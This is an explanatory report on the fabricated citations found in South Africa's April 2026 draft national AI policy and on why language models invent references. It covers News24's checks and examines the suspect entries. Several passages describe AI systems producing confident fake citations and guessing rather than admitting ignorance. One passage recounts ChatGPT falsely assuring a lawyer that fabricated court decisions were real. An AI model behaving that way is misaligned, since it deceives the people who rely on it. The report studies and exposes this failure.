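# The fabricated references in South Africa's draft AI policy and the policy's withdrawal in April 2026

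## The draft policy, its reference list and why AI systems invent citations

On 10 April 2026 the South African government published a draft national policy on artificial intelligence (AI) for public comment. On 25 April the news site News24 reported that at least six of the draft's 67 references did not exist. Communications Minister Solly Malatsi withdrew the draft the next day, citing "fictitious sources in its reference list", according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) by SAnews, the government's news agency. The formal notice of withdrawal followed on 12 June, the technology news site ITWeb reported in *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

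### From framework to gazetted draft

A national policy in South Africa sets out what the government intends to do in some field, but it is not law. Under section 85(2)(b) of the Constitution, which Malatsi cited in his notice, the President and Cabinet develop national policy, whereas a statute needs a vote in Parliament. A department normally publishes its draft in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal (officials call this "gazetting"), takes public comments and revises the text before Cabinet considers a final version. SAnews mistakenly called the draft a bill, which is a proposed statute.

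The law firm Bowmans, in *South Africa* (2026), told its clients on the day of publication that the draft was "not binding law" but did indicate the government's current approach to regulating AI. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) describes the policy in section 3.3 as the "foundational basis" for AI regulations and perhaps for later legislation. Weak evidence in the draft could therefore influence binding rules.

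Malatsi's department started from an August 2024 policy framework, on which it received 32 submissions. It consulted the rest of government through the Cabinet clusters, groups of ministries with related work, and briefed Parliament on 24 February 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie reported that by then the draft had its certificate from the state's Socio-Economic Impact Assessment System and the agreement of the directors-general, the civil servants who run departments. Baker McKenzie took this as a sign of broad support within government. It is weaker evidence that anyone had read the references, since officials would not be expected to look up journal articles at either stage.

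Cabinet approved the draft for public comment on 25 March, a decision the notice mentions together with a special sitting on 1 April. Malatsi signed the notice on 9 April, and the acting director-general, Omega Shelembe, signed the foreword the same day. The 86-page document appeared in the Gazette on 10 April, and the public had until 16:00 on 10 June to comment.

In an explanatory note, the department called the draft a "work-in-progress" and a "point of departure", with wording deliberately left open so that industry and experts could help settle definitions. Its timetable placed the final policy in the 2025/26 financial year, which had ended ten days before the draft was published. Fasken's *South Africa Publishes Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for Public Comment*, a bulletin from another law firm, gave the end of 2026/27 as the expected date, with sector-specific strategies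 to follow from 2027/28.

The draft names education, healthcare and agriculture as the critical sectors. It groups its proposals under six pillars, ranging from skills training and support for start-ups to ethics, the preservation of indigenous languages and human control of automated decisions. Riskier uses would face stricter rules, an approach that draws on the European Union's AI Act. Section 4.6 lists seven new institutions: a National AI Commission (or Office) for coordination; an AI Ethics Board; an AI Regulatory Authority to audit and certify systems; an AI Ombudsperson Office, where people could challenge automated decisions; an AI Insurance Superfund, modelled on the state's Road Accident Fund, to compensate people harmed by AI when liability is unclear; a National AI Safety Institute; and an Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre to track the delivery of public services. This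 list seems inconsistent with the February briefing, at which, according to Baker McKenzie, officials had chosen to spread oversight among existing regulators rather than create a single AI regulator.

Section 1.4 describes the department's process as "phased, consultative, and evidence-based" and in line with the National Policy Development Framework of 2020. According to the section, officials did desktop research, compared international practice, looked for gaps in existing policy, and drew on the findings of a presidential commission on the "fourth industrial revolution". They also consulted academics, companies, civil society and other departments, and a "key working group" examined what AI would mean for health, education, finance and other sectors. The section does not name the group's members.

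Readers could check the phrase "evidence-based" against the reference list, which takes up the last pages of the document. Of its 67 entries, 28 are submissions on the 2024 framework from bodies such as Microsoft's South African arm, the City of Cape Town and the Information Regulator. The other 39 are journal articles, textbooks, reports by international organisations, and press and law-firm commentary. The body of the text also has separate numbered footnotes, which begin with the definitions of AI and machine learning.

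### What a citation contains and how to check it

A journal citation gives the details a reader needs to find a specific article. Entry 37 in the draft's reference list is a useful example because it cites a famous paper and includes nearly all the usual details.

| Part | In entry 37 | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | LeCun, Bengio and Hinton | Whether these people work in the field and list the article among their publications |
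| Year | 2015 | Whether it fits the volume, since journals number their volumes in order |
| Title | "Deep learning" | Whether a search index returns a work with this title |
| Journal | *Nature* | Whether the journal exists and publishes on the subject |
| Volume | 521 | Whether the journal's archive contains it |
| Issue | absent | Which part of the volume to open |
| Pages | 436–444 | Whether the article stands on these pages, or a different one does |
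| DOI | present | Whether it leads to this article |

The issue number, if there is one, usually appears in brackets after the volume number, so "37(4)" means the fourth issue of volume 37. A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a permanent code that publishers register for a single work.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned these checks into a fixed procedure in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They searched for each title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, accepted only near-exact matches and reviewed every match by hand. Then they tested whether the identifier led to the same paper, and compared the journal, the year and the author list, including the order of names. A reference can pass the title search and still fail the later checks. For example, one model gave the exact title of a real study of cardiovascular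 fat tissue with an identifier that belonged to a paper on orthodontics.

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates references to papers that do not exist from references to real papers with wrong details. A fabricated citation belongs to the first group because the work was never published, even if the journal and the named authors are real. A wrong page number in a reference to a real paper is a much older kind of mistake, which a careless person can easily make.

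A failed title search does not quite prove fabrication. Topaz and colleagues concede that a real work could also fail if no index covers it or if the citing author has heavily reworded its title. Checking the volume and page numbers gives firmer evidence. If the journal's own archive shows a different article on those pages, and nothing with the cited title nearby, the cited article probably does not exist. Submissions to a department can't be checked this way because they have no volume or page numbers, and a reader may have to ask the department or the sender for a copy.

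### How a language model comes to cite a work that does not exist

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a program that generates text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining, adjusting it to give high probability to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. The resulting model is a very large set of numbers and contains no catalogue of publications. When a user asks for a reference, the model generates it piece by piece, each piece likely given those before it. The training text contains many citations, so the model learns their format well (surname, initial, year in brackets, title, journal, numbers), but the facts are much harder to learn. When a model produces a false statement or source in a plausible form, researchers call it a hallucination.

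For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave wrong titles that sounded right for his field. One placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005 and another at MIT in 2007; the real date was 2001.

Their argument connects generating text with a simpler task. Take a collection of statements, half of them true and half of them errors picked at random, and try to tell them apart. Any language model can serve as the judge: count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of errors in what the model generates is then at least

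2 × (error rate as a judge) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones, and δ measures how much the model's probabilities differ from real frequencies at that threshold. Both corrections tend to be small. For a birthday, |V|/|E| is 1/364, since one date is right and 364 are wrong, and ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

The remaining term, the model's error rate as a judge, depends on whether the facts follow a pattern. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow none, so a model judging a birthday that the training text never mentions can only guess. Its error rate then approaches one half, and the bound approaches 1. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of the share that never appear, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 per cent of birthdays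 appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This result holds even if the training text contains no mistakes, and it does not depend on the model writing one word at a time, which is the popular explanation for such errors.

An article's page range is arbitrary, and few people mention it outside a reference list. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested how this affects the citations a model produces. He had one model, GPT-4.1, recommend five papers on each of twenty computer-science topics without access to search, and checked the 100 results by hand. The results were more accurate for papers that had been cited more often. At around 90 citations, the model began to shift from composing a record to recalling it, and it reproduced records almost word for word only above roughly 1,200 citations.

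As citation counts rose, the model began to get titles and first authors right before other details. Co-authors and journal names were mostly wrong until a paper had about a thousand citations, and volume and page numbers were unreliable even beyond that. The accuracy of the year had almost no relation to how well known a paper was. Niimi suspects that the model supplies a year when there was a lot of research on the topic.

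The model fills the gaps with material from elsewhere. In an example from Niimi, GPT-4.1 responded to a request for articles on a marketing technique with a citation that had four authors, a 2010 date, a title, a journal, a volume and page numbers. The article does not exist, but the journal is real, some of the surnames come from one genuine paper, and the opening of the title comes from another. Someone who knows the field can miss the fabrication at a quick glance because they recognise these parts.

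His thresholds come from a small sample and a single model, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The general pattern, that models recall heavily cited papers more accurately, still seems sound. The literature on AI regulation in South Africa is young and few of its articles can have gathered a thousand citations, so a model that answers questions on the subject from memory will mostly invent references rather than recall them.

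The model could still reply that it does not know. After pretraining, developers refine it in a second stage, post-training, partly to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this effort, because most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" is worth zero, so developers who tune a model for high scores train it to guess. Nine of the ten prominent tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. Human ratings also encourage guessing because, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out, the people whose ratings guide post-training often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

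Researchers disagree about whether training could stop language models from hallucinating. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites both the account by Kalai's group and a stronger claim, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program which answers a fixed set of questions from a database, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates. They propose that tests should deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in advance. Results from recent models suggest that abstention depends at least partly on training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that one of the company's GPT-5 models declined to give a specific answer to 52 per cent of the questions on a factual test, against 1 per cent for an older model. Most models still rarely decline requests for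 references. Topaz and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of their requests, but 24 of the 26 models declined fewer than 3 per cent, and more than half of all the responses cited works that the researchers could not find.

A model without a search tool cannot check a finished reference against real publications, so it has no way to discover that volume 12 contains no such article. Adding a search tool only partly solves this. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that the model may still alter or invent details when it copies the search results. Topaz and colleagues therefore suggest that the database should supply the whole record, so that the model has nothing to fill in.

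The other safeguard is to have a person look up each title before publication, which works whatever tool produced the list. Checking the 39 entries in the draft policy's list that are not submissions would take a little over three hours, at five minutes each.

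## How News24 found and checked the references

Nobody seems to have published the results of such a check in the two weeks after 10 April. Careful readers of the draft, many of them lawyers, wrote about the government's proposals during that time.

### The fifteen days before exposure

On the day of publication, the law firm Bowmans suggested that businesses start considering their existing governance, data and contracting frameworks. Three days later, Ahmore Burger-Smidt, a director at another law firm, Werksmans, examined the draft much more closely in *Speak now or forever hold your peace* (2026). Burger-Smidt objected that the draft endorses collecting as little personal data as possible but also calls for a national effort to build large datasets, without explaining how to do both. The draft also left the meaning of "high-risk" AI to later regulations. Burger-Smidt thought that adding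 seven new institutions to the existing regulators looked like "a recipe for overlap, turf disputes, and diluted accountability". Even so, Burger-Smidt called the draft "a creditable piece of policy work" that engaged seriously with international thinking. The article does not mention the references.

Lawyers from Webber Wentzel followed on 21 April with advice for companies, in Polity's *Draft national AI policy* (2026). The newspaper The Citizen led with the proposed AI Insurance Superfund in *SA Draft AI Policy unveils superfund and sweeping oversight framework* and described it as the centrepiece of the policy. These writers had little reason to look up the cited journal articles. Lawyers who advise companies look for new duties and costs, which do not appear in the reference list on the last eight pages.

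Dear South Africa, a platform through which citizens send comments to the government, ran no campaign on the draft. After the withdrawal, the organisation said in *The Hallucinated Policy* (2026) that it does its own research before launching a campaign and that events had vindicated this caution. It does not claim to have found the false references, so its silence in April isn't evidence that anyone there knew about them.

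### Article One's letter

The earliest known challenge to the references came on Friday 24 April, the day before News24's report. According to MyBroadband (2026), a technology news site, the public benefit organisation Article One wrote to Malatsi that day about at least six fictitious sources, probably generated by AI. GroundUp's *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight* gives a first-hand account of two letters sent to Malatsi on Article One's behalf that week to request more time for public comment. One of these may be the letter of 24 April.

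MyBroadband's *Fake AI references in South African AI Policy* (2026) reports that the activist Zackie Achmat soon published part of the letter to the minister. For the letter, it links to a post on X whose ID number encodes a posting time of about 10:46 on the morning of 25 April. News24's article has the same date, but the surviving copy gives no hour, so the extract may have appeared shortly before or after the article.

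It is also unclear whether either party knew of the other's work. Both counted six, which could mean that News24 had seen the letter or that each had noticed the same suspicious entries independently. The web address of News24's article contains the date 24 April, which suggests that its reporters were already working on the story by then, and they also needed time to get answers from journal editors. News24 presented the finding as an exclusive and did not mention Article One.

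News24 appears to have been the first news organisation to report the problem. Brainstorm's *Poisoning the well* (2026) credits it with noticing the hallucinations first, but this is an overstatement given the letter, which Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings* also dates to 24 April. None of these accounts mentions anyone questioning the references in public before 25 April.

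### What each check could prove

W. Brederode and Katharina Moser wrote News24's investigation, *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026). The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures involving AI, has a copy.

The reporters started by reading the 67 entries at the end of the draft, which narrows the search but doesn't prove anything about a particular entry. Of the 39 entries in the Government Gazette (2026) that are not submissions, 21 have a DOI or a link to a particular page, so a reader can check most of those in seconds. Of the other 18, eight cite journal articles, and these eight include all five examples that News24 printed.

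News24 then searched for the journals and the titles. It found no evidence that one of the journals, the *AI Policy Journal*, existed. The entry cites the third issue of its second volume, and a journal that had lasted that long would normally have left some trace, such as a website or other articles. The failed search is therefore strong evidence that the journal does not exist, although a search could miss a very obscure publication. A failed search for a single title is weaker evidence, as Topaz and colleagues concede. News24 named only one index, Google Scholar.

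News24 looked in the issue of the *Journal of African Law* that one entry cites, and the article was not there. This proves that the reference is wrong, but a real article cited with the wrong issue number would also be missing. News24 therefore searched for the title in other journals too and did not find it. Its report left out the subtitle given in the Gazette, but this does not affect the check of the issue.

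The reporters wrote to the journals' editors about three of the entries. An editor can search the journal's full record by author as well as title, so a clear denial settles whether that journal published the article. Two editors clearly denied it. The editor-in-chief of *AI & Society* said only that he "can't locate the publication of this article", and News24 supported this with a Google Scholar search. Moonstone later reported that the editors of all three journals had confirmed that the articles had not appeared, which makes his answer sound firmer than it was.

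One of the three editors called the entry that cited his journal "definitely an AI hallucination". He was very likely right, since inventing articles in real journals is a typical language model error. But a person can also make up a reference, and an editor knows only what the journal has published, not how a false reference got into a government document. News24 was more careful and called hallucination "the most likely explanation".

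The reporters also asked Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, for help, and he checked three references and concluded that none of them existed. A second person can catch slips such as a mistyped title, and Fourie, as an academic, knows how to trace an article. It's hard to say how much more his check adds, because News24 did not report which three he chose or where he searched. His check matters more if it included the *AI Policy Journal* entry, where there was no editor to ask, than if it covered only references that editors had already disowned, whose nonexistence was already fairly certain.

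Fourie then put the same three references to an AI tool, which News24 did not name, and it returned the result "not found in common academic databases". This adds very little to the conclusion he had already reached without it. If the tool could search, it repeated the kind of search that Fourie and News24 had already done. If it could not, its response was a guess that happened to match his conclusion. In a 2023 New York case that TechCentral recalls, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court decisions it had supplied were real, and it responded that they were, although all six were fabricated.

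Finally, News24 asked the department whether it had used AI to write the text, the citations or both, and requested evidence that the articles existed, which officials could have provided by sending copies if they had read them. The department replied that it was reviewing "minor referencing discrepancies". News24 did not report receiving a copy of any article, or an answer about the use of AI. The editors' denials therefore went unchallenged, although the lack of a copy does not prove fabrication, especially if the department had little time to respond.

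The department also told News24 that work on the draft began in 2024 and that the text went through many versions. News24 did not report comparing the draft's references with those in the August 2024 document on which it builds, the department's *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2024). The framework lists 12 references, and all 12 reappear in the draft, including a textbook whose first author, Stuart Russell, is misspelled "Russel" in both lists. None of the five entries that News24 printed is among the 12, so somebody added those five between August 2024 and April 2026.

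### Why News24 gave no total

News24 wrote that at least six references "were made up" and that it could not establish "beyond any doubt" how many there were. It printed five examples and did not identify the sixth.

Many entries, including the 28 submissions, are not journal articles, which made them harder to check. A reporter who can't find such a work has no journal volume to look in and often no obvious editor to ask. Apart from the submissions, some of these entries give little more than an organisation, a year and a title. Entry 27 combines two works, one attributed to Human Rights Watch and the other to the news site IT-Online, so the list contains more than 67 references. If News24 had published a longer list of doubtful entries and even one had been real, the department would have had an easy reply.

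In the statement that SAnews carried on 26 April, Malatsi said the department's internal inquiries had confirmed "various fictitious sources", but he did not give a total either.

Later accounts turned the minimum into a proportion, which depends on which entries are counted. Six fabricated references are 9 per cent of all 67 entries, or 15 per cent of the 39 that are not submissions. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) wrote that at least 10 per cent of the references to academic sources were fictitious, probably rounding up from 9 per cent. The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy* describes all 67 entries as academic citations, including the submissions. The 15 per cent figure, also a minimum, better indicates how far a reader could trust the published literature in the list.

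News24 checked the reference list but not the separate footnotes in the body of the draft, although Brainstorm later wrote of "fake footnotes". The reporters tested only whether the listed works existed, and did not report comparing any of the real ones with the text of the draft. Nkosinathi Ndlovu of TechCentral argues that a full check should also confirm that each article "says what it is claimed to say", and thinks a junior official could do much of the work in an afternoon.

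### What the experts said about care and disclosure

Fourie was surprised that there seemed to have been no oversight, but not that an AI model had invented references. Firms, academics and governments already use these tools, he told News24, but their value "depends on close human supervision", and the false references suggested that somebody had used one without enough care. The department's own 2024 framework set a similar standard. It lists academic research among the kinds of evidence policy relies on, and adds that such evidence "must be evaluated critically".

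Anné Verhoef, a philosophy professor who directs the AI Hub at North-West University, was more critical. Verhoef considered fictitious sources in academic work a sign of irresponsible use of AI, and objected that the draft did not disclose any use of AI. Verhoef said the draft reflected "possible unethical and irresponsible use" of the technology. The department had not yet said whether it had used AI.

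Verhoef attributed the errors to AI applications being "programmed to always provide an answer". This is a simplification, since some models do decline to answer, but it is roughly true of the models most people use.

Officials may have failed both to disclose any use of AI and to take care with the references. A note that they had used AI to compile the list would not have made it more accurate, but it would have given reviewers in other departments a reason to check it. No rule required such a note. Ndlovu points out that a growing number of American federal courts make lawyers certify whether they used AI and confirm they verified every citation, while South Africa has no equivalent for Cabinet submissions or gazetted drafts. The criticism about disclosure therefore rests on academic norms. The criticism about care is easier to defend, because whoever compiled the list should have checked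 it whether or not AI was involved. Stellenbosch University (2026) took this position in its May guidance on referencing, under which authors are responsible for their references even when they use a tool.

Fourie also called it "regrettable but understandable" that people would now doubt the credibility of the whole document.

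## What the fabricated citations looked like

The reference list fills pages 79 to 86 of the draft in the Government Gazette, and the false entries do not stand out. Each has authors, a year, a title, a journal, a volume, an issue and a page range. They look more complete than several genuine entries.

### The five entries that News24 printed

The table gives the five references with their full titles from the Gazette and the evidence that News24 published against each.

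| No. | Title | Authors and year | Journal and pages | Evidence in News24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | "Challenges and Opportunities in Regulating AI: Perspectives from South Africa" | Babatunde and Mnguni, 2023 | *AI Policy Journal*, 2(3), 143–156 | No trace of the journal, and no such title in any major journal |
| 9 | "Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa: Balancing Innovation and Accountability" | Burman and Sewpersadh, 2022 | *South African Journal of Philosophy*, 41(2), 207–217 | The managing editor denies that the journal published it |
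| 10 | "Artificial Intelligence and Ethics in Emerging Economies: The Case of South Africa" | Cavaliere, McGregor and Hersh, 2022 | *AI & Society*, 37(4), 565–583 | The editor-in-chief could not find it, nor could News24 on Google Scholar |
| 33 | "Digital Rights and AI Governance in Africa: A Focus on Ethical and Legal Challenges" | Karr and Smith, 2023 | *Journal of African Law*, 67(1), 95–108 | The issue does not contain it, and no other journal seems to |
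| 56 | "The Impact of AI on Social Justice in South Africa" | Smith and Mahomed, 2021 | *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, 18(3), 313–329 | The managing editor denies that the journal published it |

The three editors' replies rule out different things. Dominic Griffiths of the *South African Journal of Philosophy* told News24 that nobody with the surname Burman had ever published there. That also rules out a real Burman paper in the journal cited with a garbled title or the wrong volume. Louise Simpson of the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* said that neither the title nor "that combination of authors" appeared in any issue. A Smith or a Mahomed may still have written a different article for the journal with someone else. Karamjit Gill of *AI & Society* left the most room for doubt.

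On its page for the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, the publisher NISC lists Griffiths as an associate editor. The page also lists Anné Verhoef, a philosophy professor. News24 quoted Verhoef's criticism of the draft without mentioning this connection. The connection doesn't weaken Griffiths's denial, which anyone can check against the journal's archive, but Verhoef was less of an outsider than readers would have assumed.

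### Entry 33, part by part

The reference to Karr and Smith is the easiest to check in full because the contents list of the cited issue is public. Cambridge University Press published the list in the same file as the *Journal of African Law*'s *Notes on Style for Contributors*.

The journal named in the citation exists, and an article on digital rights in Africa would suit it. Volume 67, number 1 appeared in 2023, so the volume, issue and year are consistent. A reader who checked only these details would probably accept the reference.

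The cited article cannot occupy pages 95 to 108, because two other articles fill them. Pages 95 and 96 are the end of Walter Khobe Ochieng's article on the presidential veto in Kenya, which begins on page 79. Pages 97 to 108 are the first twelve pages of the next article, by Julian Roberts and Edward Hoseah, on sentencing reform in Tanzania.

A page-number error would not explain the citation, because the article does not appear elsewhere in the issue. The issue has eight research articles and one shorter piece on a recent development. The other seven pieces deal with indigenous knowledge, land titles and child labour in Uganda, health care and workers' compensation in Nigeria, expert evidence in Malawi, and Morocco's competition authority. None concerns AI or digital rights, and no author is named Karr or Smith.

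The issue number could also be wrong, but News24 searched for the title in other journals and found nothing. If the reference was meant for a real article, that article has a different title and appeared elsewhere, so hardly anything in the citation would match it. This is enough to show that the citation is fabricated, although News24 quotes no editor from this journal.

### Two entries that News24 did not name

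Two more entries have the same form as the five, and News24's article does not mention them. Entry 19 cites Etale and Naidoo (2021), "Accountability and Transparency in African AI Policies: Lessons from South Africa", in the *African Journal of Public Affairs*, 9(1), pages 39–52. Entry 22 cites Fourie and Botha (2021), "AI Ethics in South Africa: Implications for Trust and Fairness in AI", in the *African Journal of Science, Technology, Innovation and Development*, 13(5), pages 677–688. This Fourie's initial is I., so the entry does not refer to Johan Fourie, the economic historian who helped News24.

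Readers can use public indexes to repeat the check on these two and on the remaining entries from News24's article. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists the full contents of *AI & Society, Volume 37* (2022). The economics index IDEAS/RePEc lists the contents of the technology and development journal. The University of Pretoria's repository holds the public affairs journal under the heading *African Journal of Public Affairs Volume 9, Number 2 (2016)*.

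| No. | Does the volume fit the year? | What the journal has at the cited place |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No journal to check | Nothing |
| 9 | Yes | A special issue on African philosophy |
| 10 | Yes, but issue 4 starts at page 1319 | Two articles on social robots, in issue 2 |
| 19 | No, volume 9 dates from 2016 | Eight articles on public administration |
| 22 | Yes, but issue 5 ends at page 661 | Articles on Nairobi's universities and on Korean innovation policy, in issue 6 |
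| 56 | Doubtful, since volume 20 also has a 2021 date | No such article, according to the managing editor |

Entries 10 and 22 contain the same kind of contradiction. Both journals number their pages continuously through the year, so each page number belongs to only one issue. Page 565 of *AI & Society* is in the June issue, not the December issue, which begins some 750 pages later. Ceyda Yolgormez and Joseph Thibodeau's article on "useless machines" takes up pages 565 to 578, and a review of research on robots and children's empathy starts on page 579. Nothing in the volume has the cited title or lists Cavaliere or McGregor as an author. This settles what Gill's cautious reply left open, at least for volume 37.

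The cited page range begins on the first page of a real article, but this may well be a coincidence. The June issue has 31 items in 400 pages, so about one page in thirteen is the first page of an item.

Entry 22 cites pages 677 to 688 of volume 13, issue 5, but that issue, published in July 2021, ends at page 661. The cited pages fall in the September issue, where they overlap with two articles: one about connecting Nairobi's universities with industry (pages 671 to 683) and one about Korea's national innovation system and its implications for Nigeria (pages 685 to 699). Nobody called Fourie or Botha wrote for any of the seven issues that year, and no title in the volume mentions AI.

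Journals often post articles online months before assigning them to an issue, so a genuine paper from 2021 could have ended up in the next volume. But the first two issues of volume 14 contain nothing by these authors either. Entry 22 is very probably fabricated. Most of the remaining doubt would be removed if the journal's editor denied publishing the paper, or if a thorough search of other journals failed to find the title.

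The case against entry 19 is weaker. Volume 9 of the *African Journal of Public Affairs* appeared in 2016, five years before the date in the reference. Its eight articles cover subjects such as corruption, river catchments and municipal performance, and none is by Etale or Naidoo. The issue is number 2 in the repository's heading and number 1 in its own front matter, but both would belong to 2016.

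Entry 19 is certainly wrong as printed, but the journal had reached volume 12 by 2021, and someone could have attached the wrong volume number to a real article from that year. Only checking the 2021 issues or asking the editor could rule this out. The entry is probably fabricated, mainly because it resembles six others that fail the same checks, but there is not yet enough evidence to say so outright.

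The volume and year in entry 9 fit, and page 207 is plausible for an issue whose introduction runs from page 121 to page 130. But an article on legal frameworks for AI would have been an odd choice for this issue, which *Introduction* (Sanni, Carman and Etieyibo, 2022) describes as devoted to African philosophy, with articles on oral tradition, decolonisation, leadership, disability and conceptions of the body. This mismatch is weak evidence by itself, because an abstract need not mention every article. The case against entry 9 depends mostly on Griffiths's statement.

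The case against entry 56 also depends on an editor's denial. The entry cites volume 18 of the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* for 2021, but ScienceGate's index page for the journal lists a 2021 article on Kant in volume 20, issue 3. Volume 18 therefore looks too early, though the mismatch only suggests a problem because a journal can publish more than one volume in a year. Simpson's denial covers every issue, so it doesn't depend on whether the volume number is right.

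Entry 5 is the only one of the seven whose journal seems to be invented, so its volume and page numbers can't be checked.

### Real surnames on articles that do not exist

After the withdrawal, The Citizen wrote that the draft's references included authors who "simply don't exist". By contrast, Nomalanga Mashinini, a lecturer in cyber law at the University of the Witwatersrand, wrote in The African Mirror's *South Africa’s AI policy cited fake research, created by AI* that the references cast the names of highly respected authors "in a false light".

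The entries give only surnames and initials, so neither claim is easy to prove. Fourie, Botha and Naidoo are common surnames in South Africa, and a search for any of them will find researchers in almost every field. The 2016 issue that entry 19 cites includes an article on government budgeting by a D.J. Fourie, who has no apparent connection with the Fourie of entry 22. A Marcus Smith published an article on the ethics of facial recognition in *AI & Society* in 2022, which is close to the subject of entry 56 by "Smith, M.", but Smith is an even more common surname, so the match means very little.

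The Hersh reference, entry 10, is different because it partly matches a real article. Marion Ann Hersh published "Professional ethics and social responsibility: military work and peacebuilding" in *AI & Society*, volume 37, issue 4, in December 2022. Entry 10 gives the same surname, initial, journal, volume, issue and year, but a different title, the wrong pages and two co-authors whom Hersh's article does not have.

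So many details are unlikely to match by accident. The entry closely resembles the false citation Niimi got from GPT-4.1, which combined a real journal with surnames from a genuine paper. The match does not prove that a language model produced the entry, because a person inventing a reference could also have taken the name from a contents page. The match does cast doubt on The Citizen's statement for at least one of the authors. An official South African document credits Hersh with an article she did not write.

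Mashinini argues more broadly that the false references "manufactured seemingly credible African scholarly authority". The journals cited support this, since four of the six real ones have Africa or South Africa in their names. Mashinini's division of the fabrications into invented journals and invented articles in real journals is less exact, because the public evidence shows only one invented journal.

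### How many of the 67 entries were false

Of the 67 entries, 28 are submissions with titles that begin with "Inputs to", four fewer than the 32 submissions the department received. They come from companies, public bodies, associations and a few individuals. Entry 44 gives recommendations for an AI strategy from the National Advisory Council on Innovation, a government advisory body. It could also be counted as a submission, but it is listed as a separate publication.

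Of the other 39 entries, 17 are journal articles, counting entry 16, which names no journal but links to one. The remaining 22 are reports, working papers, textbooks, a conference paper, a technical standard, and commentary from the press and law firms.

All seven suspect entries are among the 17 journal articles. The share of false references therefore depends heavily on what one divides by:

| Basis | Entries | If six are false | If seven are false |
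|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list | 67 | 9% | 10% |
| Without the submissions | 39 | 15% | 18% |
| Journal articles only | 17 | 35% | 41% |

News24 did not identify the sixth reference. The first column of percentages is based on the assumption that it is also a journal article, which is fair because News24 described the false references as articles in journals.

The last row is the most useful for judging the quality of the draft's academic evidence. The seven suspect entries are the only journal articles in the list whose titles concern AI in Africa. The other ten cover subjects such as deep learning, a forecasting method and the classification of heart scans, and none has Africa or an African country in its title. The list's other sources on AI in Africa are a working paper on digital platforms and employment, official reports, submissions and commentary.

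Accounts differ on the number of fabricated references. News24 reported "at least six". Malatsi later told the parliamentary portfolio committee that oversees his department that there were "at least up to a maximum of six references", as iAfrica quotes him, which combines a minimum with a maximum. ITWeb took the phrase as a maximum and wrote of "as many as six" hallucinated references.

Malatsi referred to News24's exposé in the same sentence, so he was probably repeating its number from memory rather than reporting a separate count. He did not identify the six references in the remarks iAfrica quotes. If entries 19 and 22 are both false, there are at least seven false references, not a maximum of six. If News24's unnamed sixth reference is neither of them, the total rises to eight.

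The third figure, DLA Piper's "at least 10%" of the academic references, seems to be a share of the whole list, most of which is not academic. Even counting textbooks, working papers and similar items along with journal articles, the list has only about 25 academic sources, and six false ones would be roughly a quarter of them. The figure is true as a minimum, but it makes the problem look less than half as large as it was.

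### Ordinary mistakes in the same list

Some of the other entries get details wrong but cite real works, which a reader can usually still find.

Entry 27 combines references to Human Rights Watch and IT-Online, probably because a line break is missing, so the 67 numbered entries cite 68 works.

Entry 30 cites an international standard on the concepts and terminology of AI as "ISO/IEC 20546:2019". That number and date belong to a standard on big data vocabulary. The AI standard with nearly the cited title is ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022. A language model could have made this mistake, but so could an official copying from a list of related standards, and nothing in the entry shows which did.

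The textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig in entry 54 is also real. The entry lists it as the third edition, dated 2021, but the third edition came out more than a decade earlier and the fourth is from 2021. Whoever compiled the draft's list carried this error over from the department's 2024 framework.

Entry 40, a McKinsey report on automation, also came from the 2024 framework. In both documents, the entry omits one author's initial and misspells another's surname, and its link appears to lead to the German version of McKinsey's page.

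A few slips are new. Entry 24 lists Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville under their first names, as "Yoshua, B." and "Aaron, C.", although entry 37 gives Bengio's name correctly. The link in entry 57, a paper on predicting share prices in Nepal, leads to a page for downloading the citation rather than to the paper. Someone evidently copied the link from ResearchGate, where academics share their work. Entry 56, one of the false ones, is out of alphabetical order, with Smith before Shrestha.

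Mistakes like these suggest that the compiler worked quickly and did not proofread, not that the works are imaginary. In several cases they suggest that the work is real, because a clumsy link or a stray piece of a web address shows that somebody had a real page open. The seven suspect entries have no such traces, and apart from entry 56, which is misplaced, they have no formatting errors.

### What the false entries have in common

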